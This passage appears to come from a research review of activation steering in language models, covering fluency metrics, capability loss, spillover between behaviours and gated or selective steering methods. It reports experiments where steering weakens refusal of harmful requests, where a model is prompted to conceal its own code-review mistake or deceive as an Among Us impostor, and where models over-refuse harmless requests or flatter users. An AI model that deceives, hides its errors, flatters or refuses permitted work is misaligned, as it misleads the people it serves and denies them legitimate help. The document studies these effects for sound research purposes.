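One possible explanation is that an unrelated topic conflicts with the user's request, while a change of tone or a choice of tool does not. Instruction tuning trains a model to stick to the request, which would make it harder to turn a response to "Describe a place" into a text about carrots. Another is that instruction-tuned models just need stronger steering. Macocco and colleagues recommend searching for the best settings for each model and goal.

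### Why perplexity misses repetition

Papers on steering usually check fluency by having a second model compute the perplexity of the output. Macocco and colleagues did this with OLMo2-13B and found a rank correlation of about 0 between average perplexity and judged fluency across 48 combinations of model and method. The correlation was 0.81 for a much simpler measure, the type-token ratio (the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total number of words).

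The carrot sentence shows how the two measures can diverge. "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has 10 words, of which 6 are distinct, so its ratio is 0.6. If the model writes it twice, the text has 20 words but still only 6 distinct ones, so the ratio falls to 0.3.

Perplexity moves the opposite way, because a model that has just read a sentence finds the same sentence easy to predict. Suppose each word is one token, the first copy has a perplexity of 20, and every word in the second copy gets a probability of 0.8. The second copy then has a perplexity of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the perplexity of both together is the geometric mean:

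√(20 × 1.25) = 5

With ten copies, perplexity would fall further to 1.6, which counts as an improvement. But the text would be more repetitive, and its type-token ratio would drop to 0.06.

The same thing happens in Macocco and colleagues' example texts. The third column in this table is a count of the words in each text, ignoring capital letters. The last column is an automatic measure of how closely a text's meaning matches the word "carrot". Across the whole study, this measure had a correlation of 0.97 with the judge's ratings of the concept's presence.

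| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio | Similarity to "carrot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times | 4.29 | 0.17 | 0.600 |
| Two plain sentences about roots and vitamins | 5.15 | 0.58 | 0.542 |
| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit | 17.47 | 0.90 | 0.224 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 | 0.699 |

A paper that reported only perplexity and similarity to the concept would rank the loop above the two plain sentences on both measures. It would also rank the last text as the least fluent, though the sentence is well formed. That text has high perplexity because it is short and uses "carrot" in an unexpected place. Fine-tuned models often had high perplexity for similar reasons, since their texts were shorter and used more varied vocabulary.

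Perplexity can still be useful within a single experiment, despite the correlation of 0 across many models and methods. In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), heavier steering of Llama 3.1 8B with one method raised perplexity from 26.1 to 38.4, while the share of repeated three-word sequences rose from 0.02 to 0.08. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) also describes perplexity and repetition worsening together. When only a small part of a text is repetitive, the disruption to the rest probably raises perplexity more than the repetition lowers it. A rise in perplexity as steering gets stronger is therefore a useful warning, but a low or stable value isn't evidence that the text is still fluent.

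Perplexity also averages over tokens, so a rare error hardly affects it. If a model gives 999 correct tokens a probability of 1 and one correct token a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is only 1.007. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a general version of this for copying strings of bits. If a transformer of a common type can copy some arbitrarily long string with near-certainty, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly with near-perfect perplexity. This suggests that a single invented fact in a long summary could also leave perplexity almost unchanged, although the proof isn't about fluency.

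The type-token ratio has faults too. It falls as a text gets longer, because even good writing reuses words like "the", so it is only useful for comparing texts of similar length. A random list of words gets a perfect score if none of them repeat. The ratio is also lower for simple language, as Braun and colleagues saw when they steered for readability. The correlation of 0.81 is partly a result of the judge's instructions, which gave repetitiveness as an example of poor fluency. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would detect the subtler damage that better methods might cause.

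Combining the two measures avoids some of these problems. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) proposes the score

(share of distinct word pairs)² / ln(perplexity)

Varied text with a distinct-pair ratio of 0.9 and a perplexity of 20 scores 0.27, while repetitive text with a ratio of 0.2 and a perplexity of 4 scores 0.03.

When a steering paper reports only perplexity, readers can't tell whether the method kept the text fluent or made it repetitive. Cross-entropy on ordinary text, which Li and colleagues used to measure the side effects of ITI, doesn't show this either, because the steered model only predicts text that somebody else wrote. Counting distinct words and printing a few randomly chosen outputs would take almost no effort.

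### Longer answers and larger models

The texts in Macocco and colleagues' study were at most 100 tokens long, about a paragraph. The measures changed little at 300 tokens, but that is still too short to detect answers that never end or damage that builds up over a conversation. *Model vs. User* (2026) reports that CAA raised a repetitiveness score for Qwen from 0.09 to 0.74 in multi-turn conversations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested constant steering on Llama 3.3 70B in two situations. In one, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn, while in the other it stayed below 5%.

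Macocco and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters. The larger models wrote more fluently, but steering was less effective at introducing concepts into them. Braun and colleagues, who tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, also found that larger models stay coherent at higher steering strengths, but that steering had more effect on them. The two teams steered for different things, so both could be right. The repetition in Llama 3.3 70B suggests that size alone doesn't keep a model fluent over a long conversation.

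## Loss of general capability and changes in unrelated behaviour

Steering can make a model worse at arithmetic or change its answers about immigration even when its text remains fluent. These changes show up only when someone tests for them, so the side effects that experimenters find depend heavily on what they chose to test.

In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early study of a commercial model, Anthropic looked for steering strengths that would not damage general capability. The researchers tested 29 SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, all related to social bias or political ideology. They added each feature's direction at nine strengths between −20 and 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. Steering between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on accuracy. Outside that range accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes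 became unusable.

The same range held for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. This consistency suggests that general damage depends more on steering strength than on what the feature represents. But the researchers tested only nine strengths, so the edges of the range are approximate. The accuracy figures were also noisy because they sampled ten answers per question instead of reading the probabilities directly, so they could have missed small losses inside the range.

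### A budget for lost capability

Raj replaced this kind of judgement with an explicit rule. He protected three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). For each one he estimated how much steering changed accuracy, and took the lower end of the confidence interval, L. A strength α is allowed under a budget ε if

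lowest L(α) among the three benchmarks ≥ −ε

Suppose steering changes accuracy by −0.5 points on MMLU, +0.2 on ARC and −1.1 on HellaSwag, with lower bounds of −1.6, −1.0 and −2.3. HellaSwag has the lowest bound, so it determines the result, and this steering strength fails a 1-point budget but passes a 3-point one. It fails the 1-point budget even though no measured loss is much more than 1 point, because the rule requires evidence that the loss is small, not just a lack of evidence that it is large.

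Raj tested 56 combinations of four models, seven behaviours and two directions (towards the behaviour and away from it). For each combination, Raj chose the steering strength with the largest gain within the budget, or no steering if no strength within the budget was useful. A setting passed the final test on new data only if the lower bound of its behavioural gain was above zero and it again stayed within the budget on all three benchmarks.

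| Budget (points) | Nonzero settings | Kept the behavioural gain | Stayed within the budget | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 | 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

The percentages leave out combinations for which the rule chose no steering. With a 1-point budget, that happened in 32 of the 56 combinations, and only 9 of the 56, or 16%, produced a confirmed intervention. The share of all combinations with a confirmed intervention was 71% with a 3-point budget and 77% with a 5-point budget.

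Relaxing the budget from 3 to 5 points hardly helps, probably because the rule always selects the largest available gain. A looser budget allows stronger steering, which uses up much of the extra 2 points.

These figures come from one search procedure, so they don't establish the limits of CAA. Raj tried strengths only in steps of 0.5, and he chose each layer for its effect on behaviour before looking at capability. If capability loss grows with the square of the strength, as theory predicts, a strength of 0.25 would cause about a quarter of the loss seen at the weakest strength he tried and might keep half the gain. Steering at another layer might also have reduced capability less for the same gain.

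### Losses that may be noise

A harmless intervention can easily fail the 1-point budget. Suppose steering changes the outcome on 90 of 1,500 questions, with 45 going from wrong to right and 45 from right to wrong. Accuracy is unchanged, but the standard error of the difference is √90/1,500, or 0.63 points, so the lower confidence bound is more than a point below zero.

Using three benchmarks makes a harmless intervention more likely to fail, since failing one is enough. If it had a 70% chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, it would pass all three only 34% of the time. That is close to the 37.5% that Raj observed, which supports his suggestion that cautious bounds explain part of the failures.

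Selection adds to the problem because some intervention strengths pass the first round by chance and tend to do worse on a fresh sample of questions. The 1-point result therefore mostly shows that about 1,500 questions per benchmark are too few to confirm that a loss is within 1 point. Failures at 3 points are harder to attribute to noise, because an intervention with no true loss would normally score well within that limit.

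### Controls for a specific effect

Raj tested whether the gains depended on the direction of his vectors by comparing 109 distinct nonzero settings with three kinds of control: random vectors of the same length, random vectors matched on KL divergence, and vectors built from scrambled contrast pairs. The real vectors produced a mean gain of 0.124, while each kind of control produced a mean gain near zero.

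Part of that contrast comes from the design, because a random vector is as likely to push the wrong way as the right way, so the average over many of them will be close to zero even if each one has a large effect. A better comparison is how often the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its own 20 controls. When Raj's figures for the four models are pooled, it did so in 96% of settings against random vectors of equal length, 84% against random vectors matched on KL divergence, and 72% against scrambled vectors.

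The scrambled vectors are the hardest controls to outperform, and in Llama 3.1 8B the real vector outperformed them at only 53% of settings. Luo and colleagues found that scrambling leaves some vectors quite similar to the original, and Raj rescaled the scrambled vectors to full length. With 20 draws, a vector no better than its controls would pass this test between 5% and 10% of the time. The real vectors passed far more often, which is good evidence that their direction matters.

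These controls were used only to test the gains. Running the capability benchmarks with the control vectors too would show whether they reduce capability as much as meaningful vectors of the same size.

### What MMLU can miss

The 3-point budget did not cover GSM8K, and the settings chosen under it lowered GSM8K accuracy by an average of 10.24 points. They also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.63%. Both effects tended to be larger where the steering vector was longer relative to the model's activations, with rank correlations of 0.57 for the drop in GSM8K accuracy and 0.82 for the rise in perplexity. This fits the pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, where the strength of the steering seemed to matter most.

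A GSM8K result from only 64 questions is very uncertain. If steering turned 12 right answers into wrong ones and 6 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy would fall by 9.4 points, but the 95% interval for the change would run from about −22 to +3 points. Because that interval includes zero, the drop would count as unsupported.

But Raj found 14 supported decreases among the 56 conditions and no supported increases, while noise alone would produce only one or two supported decreases. Some loss of mathematical ability is therefore very likely, though the average loss could be several points above or below 10. The conditions share the same 64 questions, so averaging over them removes less of the error than it would with separate samples.

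One likely reason math suffered so much while the protected benchmarks barely moved is that math problems take more steps. An MMLU question, as Raj scored it, requires a single choice of letter, while a math problem requires a chain of steps, and one bad step can spoil the answer. If a model gets each of eight steps right 98% of the time, it solves 85% of the problems. If steering lowers the accuracy of each step by 1.5 points, to 96.5%, the model solves only 75%.

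Accuracy on multiple-choice questions also doesn't measure how close the decision was. A model gets the same mark for giving the right option a probability of 90% as for giving it 40% and the other three 20% each. It can therefore lose a good deal of knowledge before its score changes. The score can also stay the same when the model gains and loses equal numbers of correct answers, as in the example with 90 changed answers.

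A low starting score can conceal losses too. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five steering methods on four models. Their smallest, Gemma 2 2B, scored 29% on MMLU without steering, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 0% on GSM8K, so neither score had much room to fall. (The zero came mostly from ignoring the required answer format. With more lenient marking, the steered and unsteered models did about equally well.)

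In Raj's study, the benchmark that first limited steering strength also varied by model. It was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and frequently HellaSwag for the other three. Checking only MMLU could have allowed stronger steering in those three models than the full set of benchmarks did.

### From multiple choice to free-form answers

The behavioural gains come from two-option questions as well, and they carried over unevenly when the models wrote their own answers. Raj used 24 prompts for each of three behaviours and had a language model rate the target behaviour from 0 to 4. These are the averages over the four models:

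| Behaviour | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal did not increase refusal. Hallucination rose slightly whichever way the models were steered. This is consistent with steering mainly making them less accurate, but a difference of 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 4 could also be noise.

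The hallucination vectors did generalise to some new questions. Raj applied them to 150 two-option questions from TruthfulQA that had not been used to build them, and they moved the answers in the intended direction in seven of eight cases, by 3.5 to 9.2 percentage points. The problem seems to arise when the model has to write an answer instead of choosing one. Wang, Cao and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied truthfulness vectors to written answers on other benchmarks.

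### Changes in other behaviours

The loss of general capability seems to depend on the strength of steering, but changes in other behaviours depend much more on its direction. Anthropic looked for such changes at steering strengths from −5 to 5, where MMLU accuracy had held up. Raising the strength of a feature for awareness of gender bias across that range increased measured gender bias by 10%. It also increased age bias by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily activate on text about age.

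Political answers shifted in similar ways. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50% and also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. The immigration feature changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. Someone choosing a feature by its label to shift immigration answers would have picked the less effective one, a problem that Arad and colleagues designed their output score to address. Labels also don't reliably indicate the direction of a feature's effect.

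Some side effects were beneficial. Steering with a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered bias scores in all nine categories that Anthropic tested, including a 17% reduction for age, while accuracy on the same questions held steady. In preliminary experiments on abortion and immigration, prompts had off-target effects comparable to those of feature steering.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured spillover more systematically and called it entanglement. They applied five methods to three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, steering for one behaviour at a time and testing the others on a collection of 17 datasets. Entanglement is the typical size of the change on the datasets outside the target:

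entanglement = √(average of squared changes in score)

If four scores change by +6, −8, 0 and 0 points, the average change is −0.5, but the entanglement, which is the root mean square of the changes, is 5. Squaring keeps changes in opposite directions from cancelling. It also means that an improvement counts as much as a loss, and that a shift in political views counts even though neither answer is correct.

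Reasoning was the most stable category, with entanglement below 2% whatever the target. Social behaviours, such as flattering users or trying to prolong a conversation, changed much more, and so did moral and political judgements. The highest entanglement figures were above 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and around 5% in the other two models. Steering against hallucination moved political answers to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. A test of academic knowledge would not detect any of these changes.

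Noise inflates entanglement because squared changes are never negative and so can't cancel out. If steering flipped 10 answers at random on a 200-question dataset, the typical net change would be about 1.6 percentage points, so the figures below 2% for reasoning may be mostly noise. The larger changes in social behaviour are harder to attribute to noise.

To compare methods, Siu and colleagues divided the improvement in the target behaviour by the entanglement. A vector with little effect can still get a high ratio, as when one method scored above 7 for reducing bias in two of the models. Entanglement can't be negative, so a negative ratio must mean that the target behaviour got worse, as it did with several methods for hallucination in Gemma. The team instead describes negative ratios as cases where entanglement grew more than the target improved.

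By default, the team discarded vectors that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions, as measured by KL divergence. Without this filter, entanglement rose in most cases and often more than doubled. The filter therefore removes much of the spillover, but the figures above already include its effect.

### How common and predictable the changes are

Side effects appear more widespread when researchers test more behaviours. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found a statistically significant link between 33% to 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours in each of three models, or an average of roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour out of about 66 possible. Steering Gemma-3-4B to show more or less initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent affected only 9.

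Noise is unlikely to explain most of these links, because the median significant effect was about twice the smallest one the design could detect (0.10 to 0.12), and random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007. The small effect of random directions also supports the view that changes in behaviour depend on the vector's direction.

In Raj's tests, the angle between two steering vectors weakly predicted which way steering with one would move the other's behaviour, and barely predicted how far. He steered for each of his seven behaviours, at a fixed fraction of the typical activation length, and measured the other six. Across 1,176 measurements, the cosine between two vectors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the signed effect and 0.04 with the size of the effect, ignoring its sign.

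Spillover in Raj's experiment peaked about 42% of the way through the network, where the average effect on another behaviour was 0.036. At the other six depths he tried, the average was between 0.006 and 0.016. In three of the four models, most of the layers he had chosen for their strong effect on the target behaviour were also at the 42% depth. An engineer who picks the layer with the strongest effect on the target may therefore also be picking the one with the most side effects.

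*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compares pretrained and fine-tuned models steered against social bias. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned models. A score that measured only how much the outputs changed would be the same whether steering removed 15 stereotyped answers or 15 unrelated ones, so researchers have to count each kind separately.

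The paper's proposed explanation is that fine-tuning makes activations spread out along fewer directions (become more anisotropic), so vectors for different behaviours overlap more. If this hypothesis is right, measurements in base models will understate the side effects in the chatbots people use.

### Checking the neighbouring behaviour

Goyal and Daumé argue that researchers should look hardest at the behaviours closest to the target. Their example is over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They distinguish three kinds of specificity:

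- General specificity: fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same.
- Control specificity: a closely related behaviour stays the same, in this case refusing requests that really are harmful.
- Robust specificity: the related behaviour still holds up on inputs unlike those used to build the vector.

Steering reduced over-refusal. With a difference-of-means vector, Llama 3.2 3B answered 100% of harmless requests, up from 68%. Most changes in MMLU and GSM8K accuracy were not statistically significant. The exception was a trained vector in Qwen 2.5 7B, which cut MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33% and GSM8K accuracy from 19% to 2%. Despite this damage, it raised the share of harmless requests answered by only 4 points, less than any other method did in that model.

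Some of the drops reported as not significant were sizeable, including losses of 7 and 8 points on MMLU in Llama 3.1 8B. With 500 questions per test, these results don't establish whether the model lost any general ability, so they can't support a claim that it was preserved.

The experiments show that steering a model for a benign purpose can weaken its refusal of harmful requests, even when its scores on standard ability and safety tests change little. The team had included examples of proper refusals in the data used to build the vectors, but this did not fully prevent the weakening.

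### Side effects across methods and languages

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, including prompting and fine-tuning as baselines. They used each method to introduce arbitrary concepts like those in AxBench, then rescaled eleven measures of language quality, ability and safety to a common range and averaged them. Methods that were better at introducing the concept generally had larger side effects.

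Every steering method that introduced concepts more effectively than a written prompt also caused more side effects. On the larger model, A-PSR, a method trained to imitate prompts, raised the concept rating by 1.30 out of 2, more than prompting did, but lowered the combined score by an average of 0.12. Whether the stronger effect is worth the extra damage depends on the use, and on whether a lost point of fluency matters as much as a lost point of math, since the average weights them equally.

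Weak steering sometimes improved abilities it wasn't aimed at. Reversing the direction removed those improvements or turned them into losses, so they didn't come from small disturbances in general. The theory of quadratic loss fails in this case because the small effects of steering on other tasks don't cancel out.

The side effects of steering also depended on the language of the prompt. Yang and colleagues gave the steered models instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows how ratings, on a scale from 0 to 2, changed relative to the unsteered Gemma-2-2B in the same language. Each cell gives the English result, then the average for the other four languages.

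| Method | Gain in concept rating | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.48 → 0.82 | 0.17 → 0.43 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |

The difference-of-means vector introduced the concept equally well in all the languages, but its side effects more than doubled outside English. Relevance suffered more in the other languages than in English for 11 of the 13 methods in the full comparison, and fluency did for 9. A developer who measured side effects only in English, and then confirmed that the steering still worked in Korean, would have missed most of the damage.

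## Interventions designed to lower the cost

Some of the damage that steering does to exam scores and everyday text comes from steering tokens that need no correction, so one remedy is to skip those tokens. Other methods change how many tokens or layers are steered, change how steering affects the activation's norm, or avoid steering the finished model. Several of these methods produce more of the target behaviour for the same loss of capability. But most of them need something that plain steering doesn't, such as a detector that can misfire or an extra round of training, which offsets part of the benefit.

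### Steering only where a detector finds a problem

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, put a gate in front of an existing steering method. The gate is a logistic classifier at each steered layer. For every token it outputs a number h between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the activation resembles activations from unwanted text. With a steering vector, the gated intervention is

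x′ = x + h(x)αv

ACT adapts its strength in a similar way, but this gate works with other steering methods too.

The gate is a classifier trained on 32 examples of the unwanted behaviour and 32 examples of text that should stay unchanged. Reducing the activations to their five main directions of variation before training is meant to keep the classifier from separating so few examples by chance. The classifier learns from activations averaged over each sentence, because nobody has labelled which words make a sentence toxic, but it scores single tokens when the model runs.

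The team tested the gate on prompts designed to provoke toxic text. For each method, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3% of its original value. The table gives the percentage of toxicity that remained.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
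| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| ITI | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ITI with gate | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

The last three rows list earlier conditional methods. CAST steers at full strength or not at all, depending on how closely the activation matches a stored direction. MERA scales the steering strength with the activation's distance from a classifier's boundary, and AlphaSteer learns a transformation that depends on the input.

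The gate improved both CAA and ITI on all three models. Adding it to CAA changed MMLU accuracy by no more than 0.2 points, so the gate helped by allowing stronger steering within the budget. Gated CAA also beat the three rival methods on every model. On the larger Qwen model, however, CAST beat gated ITI, leaving less toxicity with no loss of MMLU accuracy.

The budget is measured on Wikipedia articles and exam questions, where the gate should stay nearly closed, so it doesn't show what the model writes when the gate opens. The team's examples give some idea. The researchers steered a model away from bananas, as a harmless stand-in for toxic content, and gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. With ordinary CAA, the model continued the tale with a remark about computer programming, while with gated CAA it continued with the old man and his many children. But given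 a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, the model with gated CAA avoided the fruit by drifting into a confused passage about text files.

The gate confined the damage to inputs that called for steering, but did not reduce the damage on those inputs. That may be acceptable for toxicity, because a garbled reply to a hateful prompt does little harm. It would be a poor tradeoff for truthfulness, because the user wants good answers to the questions that trigger the correction.

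Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues point out that a useless classifier only returns the user to ordinary steering, because its output stays near the same value on every token. Their argument applies to a classifier that is unsure, not to the more dangerous case of one that is confidently wrong about ordinary text.

### A boundary that misread neutral text

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* contains such a case. The team fitted a logistic classifier to Llama-3.3-70B's activations on honest and dishonest answers, and another to its activations on compassionate and dismissive ones. Each classifier supplies a steering direction and a boundary m along it. Two new methods leave a token alone if its position ρ along the direction is above m, and differ in what they do below it:

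- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves the token to a fixed target s, a push of s − ρ.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) pushes the token by 2α(m − ρ). At α = 1 the token lands at its mirror image across the boundary.

Suppose m is 0, s is 10 and α is 4. StTP pushes a token at −2 by 12, and StMP pushes it by 16. For a token at −0.1, just on the wrong side of m, the pushes are 10.1 from StTP and 0.8 from StMP.

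To test the methods, the team used a system prompt to instruct the model to conceal a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, or to be cold to people in distress. They then tried to undo the prompt's effect with steering. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 100. MMLU accuracy, measured separately, was 82.2% without steering.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU (%) | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU (%) |
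|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |
| Bad prompt | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| Bad prompt, uniform steering | 75 | 89 | about 69 | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| Bad prompt, StTP | 77 | 87 | 65.8 | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| Bad prompt, StMP | 62 | 89 | 78.9 | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

All three steering methods restored most of the model's compassion. Uniform steering lowered the MMLU score by about 7 points, StTP lowered it by 4, and StMP barely lowered it.

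When used to steer for honesty, StTP lost 16 points, more than the uniform steering it was meant to improve on. The team traced the loss to the boundary. Activations on neutral text, including exam questions, fell below or close to it, so StTP treated harmless tokens as dishonest and moved them to the target. In the team's setting, the target was 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer. StMP used the same faulty boundary but lost only about 3 points, probably because it barely moves tokens just below it. StMP also restored less honesty, closing 55% of the gap between the bad and good prompts, compared with 74% for uniform steering.

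Training a classifier only on honest and dishonest answers does not teach it to put an exam question on the honest side. The control examples in Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues' method address this weakness, and adding neutral text to the honesty data might have prevented the error.

The error did not recur on a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, where StTP lost at most 0.6 MMLU points under honesty steering and 2.5 under compassion steering. On Qwen, however, the selective methods raised honesty from 31 to only 66 with StTP and 54 with StMP, while uniform steering raised it to 80. The best layer was about a third of the way through Llama but halfway through Qwen. Anyone who adopts either method therefore has to search for a layer and check the boundary again for each new model.

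The two methods look best on toxicity, which the team tested only after developing them on the other two behaviours. On Llama, uniform steering restored politeness to 85 out of 100, close to the 89 of a well-prompted model. At the same strength, however, a judge preferred its answers on ordinary requests to the unsteered model's only 6% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The figure stayed between 44% and 51% for StTP and between 49% and 53% for StMP. (The politeness scores and the preference rates come from different layers, so the comparison is approximate.)

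In the game Among Us, where secret impostors lie to their crewmates, the team steered Llama's impostors towards honesty. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. The team attributes this to honesty rather than bad play because, it argues, neither method measurably reduces capability. But StTP did measurably reduce Llama's capability when used with this honesty direction, so the impostors may have lost partly because they played worse. The StMP figure is more reliable evidence that honesty made the difference.

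### Steering fewer tokens

*A Coin Flip Per Token* drops the detector and steers each token with probability p. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. Making text more fearful or sad required steering 70% of tokens to keep three-quarters of the effect. In Gemma 2 2B, steering 49% of tokens instead of 87% lowered the reduction in toxicity only from 0.263 to 0.237, but it cut the gain in fear from 0.251 to 0.108. Steering fewer tokens also lowered perplexity and repetition.

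These comparisons keep the strength fixed, so full steering applies more total steering than sparse steering does. A fairer comparison would use weaker steering at every token, which in theory should work better than sparse steering. Suppose steering a token at strength α produces a gain of α and a loss of α². Steering half of the tokens at strength 2 gives an average gain of 1 and an average loss of 2, while steering all of them at strength 1 gives the same gain with a loss of only 1. This calculation isn't conclusive, because later tokens depend on earlier ones. But the study also found that the best strength rises as p falls, which is what one would expect if frequency and strength are largely interchangeable. The toxicity result may therefore mean mainly that full steering was stronger than necessary.

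Which tokens are steered seems to matter more than how many. One variant steered only the first 32 tokens of a text. Applied to about 90% of texts, it covered 27% of the generated tokens and reduced toxicity by 0.230, nearly as much as steering 87% of tokens at random, but it raised fear by only 0.070. Whether a text turns toxic may depend largely on how it begins, while sustaining an emotion takes continued steering.

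The study's largest improvement in fluency came not from sparsity but from three safeguards used with all of its steering methods, including full steering. They rescale each steered activation to its original length, cap how far it can lie along the steering direction, and penalise words that the model has already used. In a test on Gemma 2 2B, turning the safeguards on lowered perplexity from roughly 82 to 30 and cut repetition to about a third of its previous level. Because repetition also fell, the lower perplexity can't be an artefact of looping text.

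The experimenters switched on all three safeguards together, so their separate effects are unknown. A repetition penalty would reduce repetition in an unsteered model too. Rescaling and capping both change what reaches the later layers, so using the same vector in both conditions does not support the experimenters' claim that the safeguards leave the behavioural effect intact.

### Choosing layers for each input

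Most steering methods use the same layer or layers for every prompt. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, argue that the best layers depend on the input. They worked with yes-or-no questions about six traits, such as conscientiousness, and two models with 8 billion parameters. Their method runs as follows:

1. A small network reads a numerical summary of the prompt and ranks the model's 32 layers by how much steering at each should help.
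2. A classifier predicts from the same summary whether "yes" or "no" is the answer that fits the trait.
3. The method adds the steering vector at the top-ranked layer, then at the next, and so on. After each addition a short trial run checks whether the predicted answer has become more probable.
4. It stops when the gain levels off or the output starts to degenerate, after five layers at most, and keeps the best setting found.

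The table shows how much steering three layers raised the probability of the trait-matching answer, in percentage points. The figures are averages over the six traits and exclude questions where the unsteered model already gave that answer a probability of at least 99%.

| Choice of layers | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Same layers for every input | 20 | 1 |
| Predicted for each input | 30 | 15 |
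| Best possible for each input | 33 | 22 |

(The last row comes from trying every set of three layers and scoring each against the right answer, which nobody could do in deployment.)

Setting the number of steered layers automatically kept nearly all of the gain from steering three layers. On Llama, this also reduced the average increase in the perplexity of the model's written explanations from 9.4 to 5.6.

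The number of severe failures depended heavily on how many layers received the vector. Nelwan and Wicaksono counted 942 cases in which perplexity rose by more than 100, and 915 of them involved one trait in Llama with full strength at every steered layer. Of those 915, 30 occurred with three steered layers, 261 with four and 624 with five. When Nelwan and Wicaksono divided the strength by the square root of the number of steered layers, no trait in either model had more than 17 such cases.

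The damage appears to come from accumulated magnitude, but the paper rejects the simplest version of that explanation because the final activation's norm was no larger than usual during a collapse. It concludes that the steering direction had crowded out everything else in the activation. More total steering could still do more harm, by changing the activation's direction rather than its length. The evidence for crowding comes almost entirely from the one trait where the collapses occurred.

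The yes-or-no format weakens the case for the method as a whole. The classifier in the second step picked the trait-matching answer on 96.6% of test inputs, so it could have answered the questions without any steering. It would be more useful to know whether choosing layers this way improves long written answers, where a classifier can't supply the text. The evaluation covered the fluency of the explanations, but not how well they expressed the trait.

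The method also shifts a lot of work to preparation. For each trait and model, someone has to steer every layer separately on labelled examples, then train the ranker and the classifier. On 155 of the 206 questions where the model strongly favoured the opposite answer, no selection method changed its answer, not even the exhaustive search.

### Keeping or changing the activation's length

Adding a steering vector to an activation usually changes both its direction and its length. Some newer methods instead rotate the activation towards the steering vector and keep its length fixed. They assume that concepts are stored in the direction and that preserving the length protects fluency. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tests both assumptions on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, steering for truthfulness, sentiment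 and toxicity.

The results supported the first part. Linear probes did about as well on activations scaled to length one as on the original activations, while probes given only the length did little better than chance.

The second part did not. An example shows what can go wrong. Take an activation of length 10 that is perpendicular to the steering vector, and steer it until its cosine with the vector is 0.7. There are several ways to get there:

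| Method | Component along the vector | Everything else | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Rotate and keep the length | 7 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Rotate and lengthen by 20% | 8.4 | 8.6 | 12 |
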